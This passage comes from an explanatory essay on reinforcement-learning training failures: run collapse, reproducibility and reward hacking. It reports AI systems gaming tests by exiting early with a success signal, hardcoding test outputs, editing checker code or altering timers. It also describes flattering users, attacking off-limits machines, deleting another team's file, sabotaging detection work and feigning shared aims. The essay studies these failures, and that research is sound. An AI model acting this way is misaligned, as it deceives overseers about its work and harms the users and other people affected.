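Old answers are one source of mismatch, and software is another. Developers usually generate answers with software designed for speed and calculate updates with different software designed for training. Even with identical weights, the two programs round numbers differently and give each token slightly different probabilities. These small errors can accumulate over a long answer. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher, its probability for a 10,000-token answer would be about 22,000 times as high. In practice many of the errors cancel, but the policy that generates the answers still differs slightly from the one the algorithm assumes.

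Mixture-of-experts models are particularly sensitive to rounding differences, because a router sends each token through a few of many smaller networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on maths problems. The disagreement between the two programs grew during training, even though the system copied the latest weights across at every step. One would not expect rounding errors alone to grow in this way. Dong and colleagues argue that the errors slightly change what the training rewards, which leads the model towards weights for which the programs disagree even more.

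A correction that weights each token according to the two programs' probabilities improved the test score and slowed this growth, but did not stop it. Clipping, which is meant to keep updates small, made the problem worse when the team applied it more strongly to individual tokens. A method that clips whole answers did not show the same growth. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it covers only one model and one kind of problem.

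### Does success lead to collapse?

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) offer a more general explanation for late failures. They saw accuracy improve and then suddenly fall across five training recipes and two families of models, Qwen and Phi. In their theory, RL makes the model rely more and more on a single way of solving each problem, until it has too few methods left to maintain its accuracy.

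They propose a warning signal that compares how different answers to the same question would change the model:

index = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / ( ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖² )

Each v is the change in the model's output scores that would make one of the G answers more likely. The index is about 1 if these changes are unrelated and G if they are identical. In their runs, the index rose above its normal range before accuracy fell. They also reduced the problem by prompting the model with several methods for each question and preventing any one method from improving much faster than the others. On some tests, this raised scores by more than 10 percentage points over other recipes.

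The narrowing is plausible, since Cheng's team also found that RL reduced the variety of a model's methods, but that model became more accurate as this happened. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps, and Song's stable runs showed no late drop. Huang and colleagues allow for occasional runs that do not collapse, but these examples suggest that collapse depends heavily on the training recipe and is not the normal end of RL training.

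### Is the old reproducibility crisis back?

As in 2017, defaults hidden in software can decide whether a method works, and researchers draw conclusions from few runs. Song and colleagues used one seed for each setting in their main experiments, as Wang did for most of his 74 runs. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed runs on one or a few graphics chips, Verma (2026) says that published results are mostly the small fraction of runs that worked. In one of his comparisons, a test on 36 examples ranked the models differently from a test on 500. In another run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

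The causes are partly different, though. Henderson's team could change the apparent winner by regrouping runs of one algorithm. The most consistent language-model runs vary by less than a percentage point. Several of the collapses described here follow from settings developers can change, and a failure that happens on the same batch every time is much easier to investigate than one that affects three pendulum runs out of ten. Developers can also reduce measurement error by sampling more answers, which takes far less compute than training again.

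Computing time is a bigger obstacle to repeating runs than it was in 2017. Each of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-weight reasoning runs used 256 high-end chips for about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 chip-hours. Repeating one version with the 43 seeds from the HalfCheetah example would take nearly half a million chip-hours. Large models seem to need far fewer seeds than that to measure an average score, but if one run in twenty collapses, it would still take about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse.

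## Can designers now specify a reward that produces what they want?

Irpan also complained in 2018 that a training run can avoid collapse, end the same way with every seed, and still produce behaviour nobody wanted. An RL agent maximises the reward it is given, so any difference between that reward and the designer's aim can affect the policy it learns.

### A boat, a block and a summary

The best-known case is a boat-racing video game that OpenAI described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups. Irpan explains that collecting power-ups repeatedly earned more than finishing, so the agent kept circling through the same few as they reappeared. OpenAI reported that the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

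The robot arm that tipped its block over earned reward for the height of the block's bottom face. Tipping a cube onto its side raises the centre of that face by half the cube's width, and turning it upside down raises it by the full width. A reward based only on that height can therefore be the same for a flipped block as for one the arm has picked up slightly.

In the third case, researchers at the software company Salesforce trained a model in 2017 to summarise news articles. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. When they used RL to maximise ROUGE directly, the score rose above that of their other models, but the summaries got worse. One about the racing driver Jenson Button broke down into fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps". A summary can share many words with a good one without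 containing a complete sentence. The team preferred a model trained on a mixture of ROUGE and ordinary word prediction.

If designers reward only the finished result, such as a completed race or stack, a boat has no reason to circle and an arm has no reason to tip a block. But such a sparse reward may leave the agent with nothing to learn from, as with the combination lock. A shaped reward also rewards intermediate steps, and the agent can pursue each of those rewards for its own sake.

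Irpan had heard a story in which fixing a reward led to another unwanted behavior. A researcher wanted a simulated hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how deep the nail went. The hand punched the nail in. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan had not seen a video of this but found it plausible.

The form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged would have prevented the boat's circling. It gives each situation a score and rewards the agent for the change in score from one situation to the next, so a loop that returns to the same situation adds no reward overall, ignoring discounting.

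Irpan nevertheless called reward hacking "the exception" and considered poor local optima more common, such as the simulated runner that moved along on its back. The runner would have earned more reward by running properly, so better exploration might have fixed the problem. The boat had already found the higher reward, and a better agent would only have circled more efficiently. Reward hacking should therefore become relatively more common as agents get better at finding reward.

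### Pushing too hard against a reward model

RLHF handles goals that nobody can write down by using a reward model, but that model only approximates people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model trains against a reward model for too long.

Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. This model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those labels. They then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the gold reward.

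The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For RL, the gold reward R followed this curve:

R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the language model's drift from its starting point, and InstructGPT's penalty limits that drift. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. When d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the language model is no better than before RL, even though its measured reward is much higher.

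The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The curve for this method is d · (α − β · d). They chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results with n up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores ten points above average is then, on average, five points better than average, and the other five points are error. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse for some kinds of answer than for others, so that training moves the language model towards the answers that the reward model misjudges most.

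Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from RL than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift. The drift penalty did not raise the best gold reward for a given amount of drift, and worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

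The experiment was easier on reward models than real use in one way, because the gold model always gave the same verdict on the same pair, while people often disagree. Removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and found that the same curve fitted the results, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made things worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treated the amounts of drift and preference data as separate budgets, which is a step towards calculating how far a model can safely drift when trained on a given set of comparisons.

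Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update combined several changes, so it is not a clean test of Gao's curve, but it shows that users can approve of individual answers from a model that serves them badly.

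### How to pass a test without doing the task

Nobody can flatter the checking programs used in RLVR, but they check only what their authors thought to check. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a set of coding problems that shows how easily this goes wrong. A typical test runs the model's code, compares its output with the right answer, and reports a failure if they differ. The model can pass in at least two ways without solving the problem:

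- It can end the program, with a signal that means "finished normally", before any comparison takes place. The testing software sees no failure and counts a pass.
- It can look at the inputs used in the test and write code that returns the expected output for exactly those inputs.

A model with access to the files can also change the test. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model has to combine numbers by arithmetic, and it can edit the file containing the function that checks the result. An agent may also look up the answer. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a test with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates.

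GRPO reinforces such tricks as readily as good solutions, and it gives a rare cheat the same extra weight as any other rare success. The danger is greatest on hard problems and on problems whose tests are wrong, because a cheat may be the only answer that gets any reward.

Some researchers have tried to do without a checker by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared this with training on the true answers, using a model with 1.7 billion weights and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, self-agreement did as well on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team varied four important hyperparameters across five rewards of this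 type, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even when they combined everything that had made training steadier, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

Their theory explains both the success and the failure. If a share p of the model's answers agree with the majority, training fully on that reward would change the share to:

p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β at 1, a majority of 60% would grow to 80%, and after another round to 92%. Each real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula does not mention whether the majority is right. The model becomes surer of what it already tends to answer, which helps as long as its most common answers are mostly correct.

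When He's team trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for being certain of each word produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Training on a small set of problems avoided collapse, so the method may suit brief training on a narrow task.

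He and colleagues expect more from outside checks such as compilers and proof checkers, which do not get worse as the model improves. This argument is good for mathematical proofs, where the checker examines every step. It is weaker for ordinary software, because tests cover only some of the ways a program might be used, and a model that programs better can find more of the gaps.

### How often do current models cheat?

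In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR suspected that the rates differed partly because models could see the scoring program in RE-Bench. When the task was to make a program faster, for example, o3 sometimes altered the timer instead. It seemed to recognise that this was not what the user wanted, since it answered no all ten times METR asked whether it was. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small week-long project by outsiders, tried to repeat the finding.

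A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. These tests ask a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden code, under rules about what it may attack. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were off limits, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one task, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model kept trying until it was running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

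The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the widest current comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives some of the results.

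| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that the details of training matter more than the company's general approach. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, in which more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

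Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat, so the 0.8% rate does not tell users how often they will meet cheating in ordinary jobs. Different scenarios would give a different rate, as o3's 30% and 0.7% show. The rate also counts trivial and serious shortcuts equally, and it cannot show how a model would behave if it recognised that it was being tested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and it funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

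AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower limits, because the language model it used to read the records of each run can miss cases. Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures cheating more reliably by planting known loopholes in computing tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

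Measuring how often agents cheat also does little to explain why they cheat. In its August 2026 investigation of a group of OpenAI agents, METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how an evaluation scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Unlike the boat that circled for power-ups, which learned nothing beyond its own game, a language model has read a great deal about people who cheat and what else they do. Learning to cheat may therefore change how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid tested this by giving a model information about ways to cheat, then training it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that the team knew were vulnerable to cheating.

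After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style requests made the model behave well in conversation, but some misconduct remained when it acted as an agent.

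Three things reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct: preventing the cheating, safety training on a wider variety of situations, and, most surprisingly, inoculation prompting. This means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappeared, probably because rewarding a model for breaking rules makes it more like the rule-breakers in its training text, and cheating with permission doesn't break a rule.

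Jose and Stastny repeated the main result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail, described the loopholes to the model, and trained it with GRPO. After 24 steps it cheated nearly every time. It also did worse on tests of other behaviour, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its role. In five runs with an inoculation prompt, the model cheated just as much, but its other behaviour was about as good as that of models that had never learned to cheat. The setting is artificial, because honest solutions received no reward and the model knew the loopholes in advance, but it isolates the effect of the prompt.

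They then tried to give the model the same permission before RL by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. When asked, the model said it approved of reward hacking, even under pressure to change its answer. After RL, however, it misbehaved more than models that had received no inoculation. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without inoculation. This suggests that a model's stated view of cheating does not reliably predict how further training will change it.

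Inoculation prompting is not yet a dependable remedy either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, from 2026, that found no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code*, two models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated almost every time when the prompt was present and hardly ever when it was removed. The low rate without the prompt is useful, but the behaviour was still there and a particular phrase could bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the general concern that common remedies can hide misconduct behind triggers in the context instead of removing it.

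Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read one another's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection did not stop the spread, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat.

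The habit carried over to new work. On a new problem with no submissions to read, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents' weights never changed, so the effect lasts only as long as the earlier work stays in their context. But a real company could easily tell its agents that passing the tests is enough, and a cheating rate measured on agents working alone would miss the effect of sharing results.

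### Has the problem shrunk?

For many tasks, the gap between the reward and what the designer wants was never large. A Go program can be rewarded for winning, and a simulator can measure a walking robot's speed and balance directly. Reward models then made it possible to train for goals that no formula captures, and a few thousand comparisons of behavior could work where careful reward shaping often failed. In this sense, designers can specify much more than they could in 2018.

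The weak point has moved from the reward formula to whatever stands in for the designer's judgement, such as a reward model, a set of tests or a user's thumbs-up. It also matters more now relative to the problem Irpan saw most often, which was that agents could not find better behaviour. A pre-trained model can find many ways to get a reward, including some that the designer overlooked, so for language models reward hacking is no longer the exception he took it for.

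The evidence does not show that more capable models cheat more often. AISI saw no such trend, Gao's larger language model did not exploit its reward model more than the smaller one, and some of the most capable models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests. Developers can evidently train much of the behaviour away, at least where someone has thought to test for it.

The possible harm from each case has grown. The boat wasted some simulated time, while an agent with access to real computers can delete other people's work or attack a system outside its task. Developers also use agents on a far larger scale. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs, and someone who cannot check the results will not know which runs were affected.
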